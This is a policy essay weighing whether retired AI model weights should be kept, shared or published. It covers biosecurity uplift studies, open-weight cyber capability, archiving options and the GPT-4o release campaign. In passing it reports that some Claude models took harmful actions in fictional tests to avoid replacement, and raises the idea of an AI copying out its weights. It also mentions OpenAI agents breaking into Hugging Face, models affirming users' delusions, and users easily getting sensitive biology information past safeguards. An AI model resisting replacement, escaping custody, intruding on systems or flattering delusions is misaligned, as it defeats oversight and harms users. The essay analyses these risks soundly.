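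OpenAI got less encouraging results when it cut the amount of biological text in some of gpt-oss-120b's training data by about half. The model did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that cut. Halving the text may be too little, since a model can learn most of the same facts from the remaining half.

A model that never learned a dangerous subject is safer to publish than one that learned it and was then trained to refuse. Developers have to filter the subject out of the data before training, so they cannot add this protection to a model they are about to retire. An assessor can still ask what the developer removed from the training data.

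### Whether the models now being retired helped novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps people do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The developers' safety filters were switched off, so the trial is a fair guide to what people could do with released weights.

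Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though this difference could also have been due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

With only nine people completing the sequence, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, and might have finished more tasks with more time. The results rule out a huge effect but not a doubling, and doubling even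 a small chance is serious when the outcome could be an epidemic.

Another study of the same generation of models found a large effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

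The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could find the right answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could do the laboratory work. The first study was small, and ten participants supplied all the results for six of its eight problem sets. But together the studies suggest that laboratory skill is the main obstacle for a novice, and a person who already has that skill might gain more from a model than either group of novices did.

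Almost 90% of the participants who used AI in Zhang's study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Publishing the weights of such a model adds less risk because users could already get this information from the hosted version. It still adds some risk, because a developer can ban users it catches on the hosted version.

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, the generation that developers are retiring at the end of 2026. Their results are therefore better evidence about old weights than about current models, which are much more capable.

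### Newer evidence from cybersecurity

The laboratory results give little reassurance about cyberattacks, because a novice doesn't need manual skill to attack a computer network. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

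Commentators disagree about how much is left to protect. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models have made it largely pointless to debate restrictions on closed ones. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models.

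CAISI's finding is a good reason to keep recent weights secure, but not to worry much about a model from 2025. Somebody planning an attack in December 2026 would choose GLM-5.3 or a later model over one that its developer has just retired. AISI also found that the leading open-weight models cost less to use than the older closed models they matched. On tasks that both models could solve every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

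### Where the age test fails

The test assumes that a better model can do everything a worse one can. This is roughly true of the general ability that benchmarks measure, but a withdrawn model can be dangerous for other reasons.

**Unusual abilities.** Most estimates of *g* rely on indexes that score abilities such as reasoning and programming, but don't measure how well a model imitates a particular person's voice from a short recording. Microsoft removed the code for VibeVoice because of how people were using its speech, and other models' progress in programming would not address that concern. An assessor needs to estimate a separate *g* for the ability in question by looking for an open-weight model that already has it. If there is none, the model fails the assessment regardless of its age.

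An old model could become more dangerous after its release than any test showed beforehand, because people keep finding ways to get more out of models by training them further or connecting them to new tools. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and acknowledged that better ones might have raised their scores. New methods will usually improve newer open-weight models at least as much, so they affect the total danger more than the share that the old model adds. They matter most when the old model has an unusual ability that they strengthen.

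Someone who can examine the old weights may find weaknesses that the hosted successor shares, because developers often build a new model with much of the same data, design and safety training as the last one. An open-weight model from another company reveals much less about the successor, even if it is more capable. The risk is greatest just after retirement, when the successor is still in service, and falls as the developer replaces that model too. A developer could check for this risk by testing whether known attacks on the old model also work on the new one.

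Models can memorise personal data as well as songs and books. If an old model can reproduce someone's home address, releasing it can harm that person even if a better model exists, because the better model may have memorised different people's details. Any check for memorised material before a release should therefore cover personal data, and models trained on customers' private conversations need an especially careful check.

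**Dependent users.** Some people become attached to one model's manner, and for a few of them the attachment is harmful, for instance if the model agrees with their delusions or encourages them to withdraw from friends. A more capable model is no substitute for these users, so the age test doesn't capture this harm. The developer of a hosted model can change its behaviour or direct a user in crisis to help, but a person running the weights on their own has no such protection. This attachment is also why many users want a release, as the later section on GPT-4o discusses.

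These exceptions call for different evidence, and the developer has most of it. An outsider can work out *a* and *g* in a few minutes from public dates, but can seldom find out what a hosted model has memorised or how closely its successor resembles it. A third party that publishes weights without the developer's help would be guessing about both.

### The case for openness

A decision about release depends on the benefits as well as the harms. AISI, whose job is to look for dangers, also lists benefits of open weights. Organisations can run a model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it without fear that a provider will change or retire it. Some safety research is impossible without the weights, because researchers have to see what happens inside a model as well as what it writes.

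Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, gives examples of people whom commercial services neglect. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in its response, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

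A fair assessor would apply the age test to these benefits as well as to the risks. If a better open-weight model is already available, a hospital or a programmer gains little from an old one. The remaining benefits depend on that particular model, such as repeating an experiment that used it. General arguments for openness therefore support publishing retired weights less strongly than they first appear to.

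Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, would match the precautions to the model's distance from the frontier. They recommend outside audits for a release that goes beyond the best closed models, and only simplified checks for one well below them. They also describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then customers could use it through an API, and the company published the weights last. A developer that wants to publish a retired model has already completed the API stage, and often has a year or more of records of how people misused the model.

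### The 2026 dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish the weights within days. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that the company stopped accepting subscriptions after three days because demand was so high, and that publishing the weights would let other firms run the model on their own computers. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when the weights came out.

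The loudest objection came from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes him calling open-weight models "effectively ungovernable". He also argued that if companies can get nearly the best AI for free, investors will stop paying for new data centres and governments will end up providing AI as a public service, which he considered a "dystopian hellscape".

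David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that the leading closed companies wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Both men had an interest in the outcome. Ball's employer sells access to closed models, and Sacks reportedly had stakes in nearly 500 companies with ties to AI.

The US government reportedly considered putting Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist and making American firms answerable for risks from hosting Chinese models. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of training Kimi K3 on the output of American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. ChinaTechNews argued that a ban would only handicap American researchers, since everyone else could still download the model. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

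The dispute offers some support for releasing retired models. Ball was objecting to a model about three months behind the frontier, and even he wrote that he "might be fine" with open weights at that level of marginal risk. A model retired after a year is much further behind. His economic argument is also weaker for old models, which attract few business customers.

Few companies determine *g*. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. If Beijing or Washington stopped such releases, *g* would grow by about a month every month, and models retired after that might fail the test at an age when they would pass today. Models that had already passed would be unaffected, because nobody can recall the open-weight models that matched them.

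## What retirement costs, and ways to keep a model without publishing it

Some people need the exact model they used before, even when a better one is available. They include scientists repeating an experiment and programmers whose products depend on that model's behavior. Their needs justify a public release only if nothing less drastic would meet them.

### Biomedical papers that depend on retired models

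If researchers test how well a language model summarises patients' notes, others can repeat the test only while the model is available. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how often such repetition becomes impossible. They collected more than 60,000 abstracts published since 2022 from PubMed, a database of medical research. They used GPT-4o to extract the names of the models researchers had used, and two people checked 50 of the results. Then they looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most used models.

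Those models came up 8,931 times in 5,242 papers. In 42% of these mentions, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years of publication. Only 2.9% of all mentions were of a model that had already been retired when the paper appeared. But the delay before publication can take up much of the time a model is available. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a third appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

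Open-weight models, which have no retirement date, made up 12% of mentions. Of the commercial models with an identifiable version, 54% were at risk.

The 42% figure is now too low. Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o, with about 1,300 mentions, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since set one for 14 January 2027. Every mention published in the two years before that date now counts as at risk, which could raise the total to as much as 56%. Part of their own study may also become impossible to repeat, because they used GPT-4o for it.

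The study measures whether a model is available, not whether anyone has tried to repeat the research or would get a different answer. It may also miss some unrepeatable papers, because developers can alter a hosted model without changing its name. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that authors report the exact version they used. For work that must stay repeatable for years, they recommend using open-weight models and archiving the weights alongside the paper. This advice comes too late for papers already published. To check one, a researcher would have to send the original prompts to the original model, which is possible without making the weights public.

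### What programmers do when a model shuts down

Kim examined 22,555 commits (saved changes to a program's code) from 17,703 projects on GitHub. Of these commits, 5,139 matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Two people read a sample of 300, and Kim used their judgements to correct for commits that the search had wrongly included.

An estimated 82% of the changes came after the model had shut down, though this isn't the share of programs that broke. The readers classed 40% of these late changes as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no fault. Some faults were hard to notice. For example, when one program could no longer reach its model, it identified every animal as a golden retriever.

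Longer notice seems to help, though the relationship is loose. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice of its retirements, and 89% of changes came late. For an OpenAI interface with a full year's notice, about 13% came late, but for an OpenAI preview model with six months' notice, 97% did.

Most of the repairs were small. A typical program that only sent prompts to the model needed six new lines of code, but one built on a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700. Only 8% of the changes replaced the model with another company's, and most of the rest replaced it with another model from the same developer.

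Most of these programmers therefore needed more time or a better warning. Publishing the weights would have helped few of them, because they would have had to run the old model themselves. Customers who lose a fine-tuned model have a stronger case for publication, but they could run it only if the developer also released the fine-tuned weights.

### The historical case, compared with games

The vale.rocks essay points out that the public can no longer use the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, though historians will probably write about its launch for decades. It also warns that retirement can protect a company from criticism. If a company withdraws a model after a journalist reports that it is biased, nobody outside the company can check the report.

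Saved conversations preserve part of this history, but only the answers to questions people thought to ask. If researchers discover a new kind of bias in 2030 and want to know whether it was already present in 2023, they would need to put new questions to the old model. A video of a game also loses something, because the viewer can't play, but it still shows levels that the designers fixed in advance. On this point, the case for keeping a working copy is stronger for models than for games.

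In other ways the case for games is stronger. People made them to be enjoyed, so a game that only historians can use has lost most of its audience. An old model's historical value depends much less on how many people can run it. A game cartridge also usually contains the whole product, while ChatGPT combined a model with hidden instructions and filters. An archive of only the weights would not preserve everything ChatGPT's users experienced.

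Preserving nearly everything is also more realistic for hosted models than for games. There are many thousands of old games, and their owners may be hard to find, but Anthropic had retired 20 model versions by December 2026. A handful of companies could save most of the history of hosted language models by keeping their own files.

### Six ways to keep a model

| Arrangement | Whom people have to trust | Who still goes without |
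|---|---|---|
| The developer stores the weights | The developer, to keep the files and protect them | Everyone outside the company |
| The developer continues to sell access | The developer, to keep running the same model | People who cannot pay, and researchers who need to see inside the model |
| Researchers get supervised access | Whoever selects the researchers and checks their work | Ordinary users and businesses |
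| The developer deposits a copy with a library or public body | The institution, to secure its copy and apply the agreed terms | Anyone whom the terms exclude |
| The developer publishes the weights after a delay | The developer, to keep its promise, and later everyone who downloads them | People who need the model during the delay |
| The developer publishes the weights at once | Everyone who downloads them | People without the hardware to run them |

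A developer can combine these arrangements, or begin with storage and move to a more open one later.

### Keeping the weights in storage

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of released Claude models and of future models it uses significantly within the company. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Kim compares the retirement policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and mentions such a promise only from Anthropic.

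Storing a model costs much less than running it. Grok 2, an older model from Elon Musk's company xAI, takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs eight GPUs (the specialised processors that run AI), according to its download page. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, storing it would cost about $120 a year. If each GPU rents for $2 an hour, running it all year would cost about $140,000. Security would add to both figures, but the difference explains why a company might keep every model and run only a few.

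To repeat an old study, researchers also need the original settings. For example, many older studies specified a "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, but the latest version of Anthropic's API rejects that setting. A developer that wants its archive to be useful should therefore keep the old interface and documentation with the weights.

Storage alone helps nobody outside the company, though every other arrangement depends on it. Outsiders also cannot check whether Anthropic is keeping its promise. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter asked who decides what counts as significant use. The answer matters for models that only Anthropic's staff have used, since publicly released models are covered either way.

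### Häggström's case for deleting a dangerous model

Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. And in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hopes they will be less inclined to do so if retirement is less final.

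In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that these reasons together make a considerable case, but rejects the last one. In his view, if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, they should never have built it. His objection doesn't defeat the argument, because a company that has already built such a model still has to decide what to do with it. But the argument only supports keeping the weights, not publishing them.

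Häggström's main objection to the promise is that Anthropic might need to destroy a dangerous model completely. The company might discover, after releasing a model, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons or breaking into computers. If the weights were kept, a thief might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He therefore thinks Anthropic should not have promised unconditionally to preserve the weights.

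Claude Mythos Preview is close to the example in Häggström's essay, since Anthropic restricted it because of its cybersecurity abilities. But deleting the model would destroy the best evidence of how it acquired those abilities, and would give only temporary protection if open-weight models soon catch up. A reader of the essay suggested keeping a dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date. Anthropic could also add an exception to its promise to preserve model weights and state who may invoke it.

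Häggström's argument has little force for an ordinary retired model that newer open-weight models have overtaken.

### Whether a model's own interests matter

Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake. Before retiring a model, it now interviews the model about its development and use and keeps the transcript with the weights. It does not promise to act on any preferences the model expresses, and it acknowledges that the context of the interview can bias the answers.

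Commentators disagree about whether the question makes sense. The programmer Simon Willison called current models "a stateless bag of floating point numbers". Discussing this remark, a reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter said that people with severe amnesia also form no new memories, but nobody concludes that they have no experiences.

If models do have interests, preserving them would be a sensible precaution, because a company can't undo a deletion. It is less clear whether publication would be good for them. A model that benefits from running might benefit more from publication than from storage, but strangers could also run it in ways that harm it, and nobody could stop them. Another of Mowshowitz's readers warned about open weights for AI derived from humans, citing "Lena", a short story by the writer qntm in which people copy a scan of a man's brain and put the copies to work.

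If a developer kept a model available on its own servers, somebody would remain responsible for how people treat it. Concern for model welfare is therefore a good argument against deleting a model, but a weak one for publishing its weights.

### Continued paid access

Claude 3 Opus is the clearest example of a model that stayed available after its retirement. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it in the Claude app for all paying subscribers and offered API access on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant these requests "liberally". Anthropic chose this model because many users and researchers were especially fond of it. It also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, after the model expressed interest in its retirement interview in sharing its reflections.

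The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* stresses that this was an exception, and Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. Wolfrath and colleagues counted Claude 3 Opus as retired and found 70 biomedical papers that used it. The exception is useful to science because researchers who want to check those papers can apply to use the model.

Continued access keeps the developer's safeguards in place and lets people use the model much as before. The main obstacle is cost, which subscriptions might cover for a popular model but almost certainly not for an obscure one. If a model costs $140,000 a year to run, 1,000 subscribers could cover this for $140 each, but ten researchers would have to pay $14,000 each.

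According to the vale.rocks essay, *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history and facilitate research* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2024) proposes that developers run old models on request. Users would pay for the computing and for monitoring against misuse, and the law would protect developers from penalties for offering outdated models. At the same assumed price, running Grok 2 for one week would cost about $2,700, which a research grant could cover, and several groups could share the week.

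The vale.rocks essay argues that companies are unlikely to agree, since an old model can embarrass them and they have little to gain. It also objects that only people with money would get access, and that a company could turn away a journalist working on a critical story. But a company may sometimes offer access without a change in the law, as happened with Claude 3 Opus. The objection about journalists is harder to answer, because under this arrangement the developer decides who may use the model.

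### Supervised access for researchers

A developer can let researchers study the weights themselves without giving anyone a copy. The researcher sends a program to the developer, which runs it on the secure computers that hold the weights, checks the results and returns them. The researcher could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises.

This would meet nearly all the scientific needs described above. A medical researcher could rerun an old experiment, and a historian could ask an old model new questions. The developer would have to pay for computing and for staff to review the work, but it could charge fees or run each model for only a few weeks a year.

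An independent panel could choose the projects so that the developer couldn't turn down its critics' proposals. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the weights on the day it retires the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the code. An inspector with access to the file could then confirm that researchers were using the original model.

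People who simply liked talking to the model would get nothing from this arrangement, and neither would a company that wants to keep using it in a product.

### Deposit with a library or public body

A deposit gives a copy of the weights to an institution independent of the developer. When Vale shared their vale.rocks essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested "some kind of centralised charitable foundation" for old models. The reader wanted the models for safety research, because comparing many different models lets researchers test theories about why AI systems develop harmful aims.

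Johnson and Obradovich also suggested a public or third-party host, which could spread its costs over many models. According to the vale.rocks essay, such a host would probably have too few users to be financially viable. This is a fair objection to a service that runs old models all the time, but a library that mainly stores models and only occasionally runs one would need much less money.

Security would probably cost more than storage, because a library with the weights of every leading company would be an attractive target for thieves. One precaution is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among five trustees, so that any three of them can unlock the files together. The library could then store the weights for years without being able to run them, and a thief would get only unreadable data. The deposit agreement would also need to require the library to keep the weights confidential,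 or the developer could lose trade secret protection.

Laws that require publishers to give copies of books to national libraries generally cover published works, and a hosted model's weights are unpublished. Depositing them therefore depends, for now, on the developer's consent. A legislature that wanted to require deposits could base the terms of access on the US exemptions for preserving software.

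### Release after a delay

Game companies have published the source code of old games, the instructions that programmers write, for decades. id Software released *Doom* in 1993 and published its source code in 1997, initially for non-commercial use. It later put the code under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone use and change the code as long as any versions they share carry the same terms. It published the code for *Quake* about three and a half years after the game's release, and for *Quake III Arena* after nearly six. Electronic Arts published the full source code of *Command & Conquer*, a 1995 strategy game, in 2025.

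These companies published the code but kept the copyright in the levels, art and sound, so people still had to buy the original game or make their own content. id Software could therefore help programmers adapt *Doom* for new machines without giving up sales. An AI developer cannot split its product as easily, because nearly all the value is in the weights.

xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after it launched the model. Musk called the release "Grok 2.5", but the company's own page calls it Grok 2. The licence, in the version published by xAI (2025), allows people to use, copy and share the model for research and non-commercial purposes. Businesses may use it if they follow xAI's rules on acceptable use. Nobody may use it to train other AI models, apart from fine-tuning Grok itself.

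The licence is also revocable, so an archive cannot rely on keeping it. If the licensee breaks the terms, the licence ends immediately and the licensee must delete every copy of the model. The licence also ends if the licensee joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes copyright, which could affect a publisher or university that holds a copy for research.

Musk promised in August 2025 that xAI would also open Grok 3 in about six months. *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* (Alomar, 2025) took this to mean the model's launch, but Grok 3 had been in use since February. In February 2026 Musk answered "Yes" when someone asked whether xAI would still open it, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)* still listed the model as proprietary in July.

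xAI had also dropped Grok 3 from its API on 15 May and redirected requests for it to Grok 4.3. Wolfrath and colleagues found 69 biomedical papers that used Grok 3. Researchers who rerun the code from one of these papers may get answers from a different model without seeing an error message.

A promise on social media is weak protection for anyone counting on a release. A developer could make a stronger commitment by signing a contract with a library. The contract should set a date for a safety review, and the model should be published only if it passes.

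### Immediate release by the developer

xAI published its first model, Grok-1, much sooner. In xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), dated 17 March 2024, the company released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. It had introduced the Grok chatbot only four and a half months earlier and did not announce the successor, Grok-1.5, until later that March.

xAI published the "raw base model" from the first stage of training, before any fine-tuning for conversation, rather than the chatbot that people had used. Historians can learn a good deal from a base model, but researchers cannot use it to repeat an experiment on the chatbot, and users would not recognise the way it responds. It also lacks any training the company later gave the chatbot to refuse harmful requests.

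Releasing the finished model immediately would meet the widest range of needs. Researchers could study it without asking permission, and copies would outlast the developer. Release would cost the developer little money, but it would expose the developer's secrets, and the developer could never withdraw the model or restrict how people use it.

Publishing a model also does not guarantee that people can use it. The Grok 2 page recorded 7,813 downloads in a month but listed no company that would run the model for customers. Anyone without eight powerful GPUs would have to rent them. For a user who wants to chat with an old model, continued paid access would be more convenient and much cheaper.

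### If the developer fails or is sold

Anthropic's promise lasts at least as long as the company, so outsiders would lose its protection if the company closed, which is when they might need it most. A model whose developer has closed and whose weights nobody wants to buy is the closest AI equivalent to a game whose publisher has disappeared.

A sale is more common than a closure. A company that is sold whole normally keeps its property and contracts, but the new owner can change any policy that was only a public statement. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) uses the company's new name. Musk's promise about Grok 3, which he repeated days after the sale, is only a public statement.

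A company that bought xAI could revoke the Grok 2 licence, which xAI can transfer in a merger or acquisition, but nobody can revoke the Grok-1 licence for people who follow its terms. Similarly, ZeniMax bought id Software in 2009, and id has not published the code of the engines it built after *Doom 3*, but everyone kept their rights to the game code it had already released.

A buyer sometimes takes only selected assets, so it could buy the weights without taking on the promise to preserve them. It might want the weights for a new product, or it might delete them to save money.

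If a US company goes into liquidation, a court-supervised trustee sells its property, including any model weights, to pay creditors. The best offer for the weights may come from a company with poor security. Some weights won't sell. In that case, the trustee can use Section 554 of the US Bankruptcy Code to "abandon" them if they are burdensome or have little value to the creditors. Abandoned property normally goes back to the bankrupt company, not to the public, and by then the company has no staff or money.

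When an AI company goes bankrupt, its model weights will most likely disappear. If the company rented its storage, the provider will eventually delete the files because the bills are unpaid. A cloud partner that served the model may still have a copy, but its contract may require it to delete that too. By contrast, a bankrupt publisher's games survive on the cartridges that players own.

A bankruptcy trustee might also have no money to guard a dangerous model. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon property contaminated with toxic waste if doing so would violate laws that protect public health. A state could argue that the same principle prevents a trustee from leaving dangerous weights unguarded. No court appears to have considered this argument, and the state would have to identify a specific safety law that the trustee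 was about to break.

If a former employee kept a copy of the weights and publishes it after the company has closed, there may be no one left with a reason to sue, provided nobody has bought the company's rights. Abandonware sites rely on this situation, and it is the strongest reason to expect that leaked weights would be tolerated. It does not make the publication lawful, however. In the United Kingdom, for example, a dissolved company's property usually passes to the Crown, so the government could own the rights.

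A developer can prevent most of these problems while it is still solvent. Software companies already use escrow, in which a neutral party keeps a copy of a program's source code and gives it to customers if the supplier stops supporting the program. An AI developer could deposit its weights with a library on similar terms and pay in advance for storage and security.

In such an agreement, the developer should give the library its copy and its rights at the start rather than promise to hand them over later, because US bankruptcy law often overrides contract terms that take effect only because a company has gone bankrupt. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code would then help the library, because it lets licensees of intellectual property, including trade secrets, keep their rights even if the trustee rejects the agreement.

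## A worked example: the proposal to release GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 as a single model for text, images and sound, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Its supporters first asked OpenAI to keep it in ChatGPT. Now they ask the company to publish the weights, or at least not to delete them. They address all their petitions to OpenAI, and have not used any of those described here to ask anyone to take the weights without its consent.

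### From keeping access to asking for the weights

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI later said that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

In late September, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model sometimes answered them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. OpenAI described this as a safety measure, but many supporters felt they were paying for one model and getting another.

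GPT-4o's final retirement came as a surprise. In November 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would end API access to one version of the model, but it had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

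The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) rejected that figure, objecting that OpenAI was counting about 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from the same month, added that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, so they had to change back by hand.

Both objections are reasonable, and the figure probably understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. But if OpenAI did count 800 million users, 0.1% is 800,000 people a day, far more than have signed any of the petitions. The figure helps explain why OpenAI stopped running the model in ChatGPT, but it has little bearing on whether the company should publish the weights.

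The largest petition, which began in April 2025, asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API. It had 23,930 signatures on 11 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). Petitions to release the weights have far fewer signatures. *Open Source GPT-4o*, which Jacqui Damore started in August 2025, had 1,966 by May 2026. *Save GPT-4o*, which proposes a non-commercial research licence, had 472 in October. Most signatories therefore asked for continued access to the model, which OpenAI could provide without releasing the weights.

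In late July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 licence. QbitAI reports that the coalition also asked OpenAI, if it was still undecided about publication, to at least promise not to delete the model.

On 7 October a supporter known as BlueBeba proposed an "archival" release, in which OpenAI would adopt a policy for all its retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence, but keep its training data, methods and internal tools private. BlueBeba compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. By 11 October OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's requests for the weights.

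OpenAI is ending API access to GPT-4o in stages. It shut down the original May 2024 version on 23 October 2026. The August and November 2024 versions will follow on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI lists 20 January as the shutdown date for the versions used for spoken conversation.

The March 2025 version is no longer available. OpenAI offered it to developers only as "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that always pointed to the version then in ChatGPT, and removed that name in February 2026. It never published a dated version that developers could keep using. A customer who still pays for GPT-4o today is therefore using an older version than the one the coalition wants.

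### What 61,846 posts say about the campaign

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Yiwen Wu examined why people wanted to keep GPT-4o. Wu collected 61,846 original X posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, from 6,270 accounts and in 38 languages. Wu drew up categories, tested them on samples, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts.

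About 40% of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model. Each post could count towards two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
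| Wider public or ethical value | 25% |
| Help with particular work, or a shared history of it | 11% |

Only 2.3% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another model. Wu concludes that a technically newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for its users.

The study supports that conclusion for the people who posted, but it cannot show how common their view is, because people who were happy to switch had no reason to use the hashtag. The percentages also describe posts rather than people, and the average account wrote almost ten posts. OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January, after which other researchers will not be able to repeat the sorting with the same model.

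### What kind of withdrawal this is

OpenAI said that a newer model had replaced GPT-4o and that few people still chose it, which fits the definition of a retired model. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents people suing OpenAI over GPT-4o, gives a different explanation. In *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), its director, Meetali Jain, said that OpenAI appeared to be trying to avoid liability. She pointed out that the company announced the retirement one day before a California judge allowed thirteen lawsuits to proceed together.

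The earlier history supports OpenAI's account. OpenAI first removed the model on 7 August 2025, nearly three weeks before Adam Raine's parents filed the best-known of these lawsuits. It also kept selling GPT-4o to developers for months after February 2026, which would be odd if it considered the model too dangerous to offer. But OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, and the lawsuits gave it another reason not to bring the old model back.

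GPT-4o therefore probably counts as a retired model, but a safety complaint about it remains unresolved. Anyone proposing its release should have to answer that complaint, as they would for a model withdrawn after misuse.

### What the law allows OpenAI and a third party to do

OpenAI can license its own weights to the public, but other people's copyright could still restrict the release. GPT-4o is one of the two models in which the Munich court found song lyrics. If OpenAI loses its appeal, publishing the weights could infringe the songwriters' rights in Germany. OpenAI would then have to get a licence from GEMA or remove the lyrics through further training, and that training might change how the model behaves.

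A third party has no lawful way to publish GPT-4o without OpenAI's permission, because the public never received the weights or a licence to them. Trade secret protection is strong while OpenAI still sells access to the model, and the shutdown in January will not end it, since OpenAI may go on selling dedicated capacity to some customers.

BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considers the model outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to keep locked away forever. Both can be true, because a retired model can still be useful to competitors. Publishing the weights would also reveal the model's size and structure, which OpenAI has never disclosed. Damore's estimates of the size range from 200 billion to 500 billion weights.

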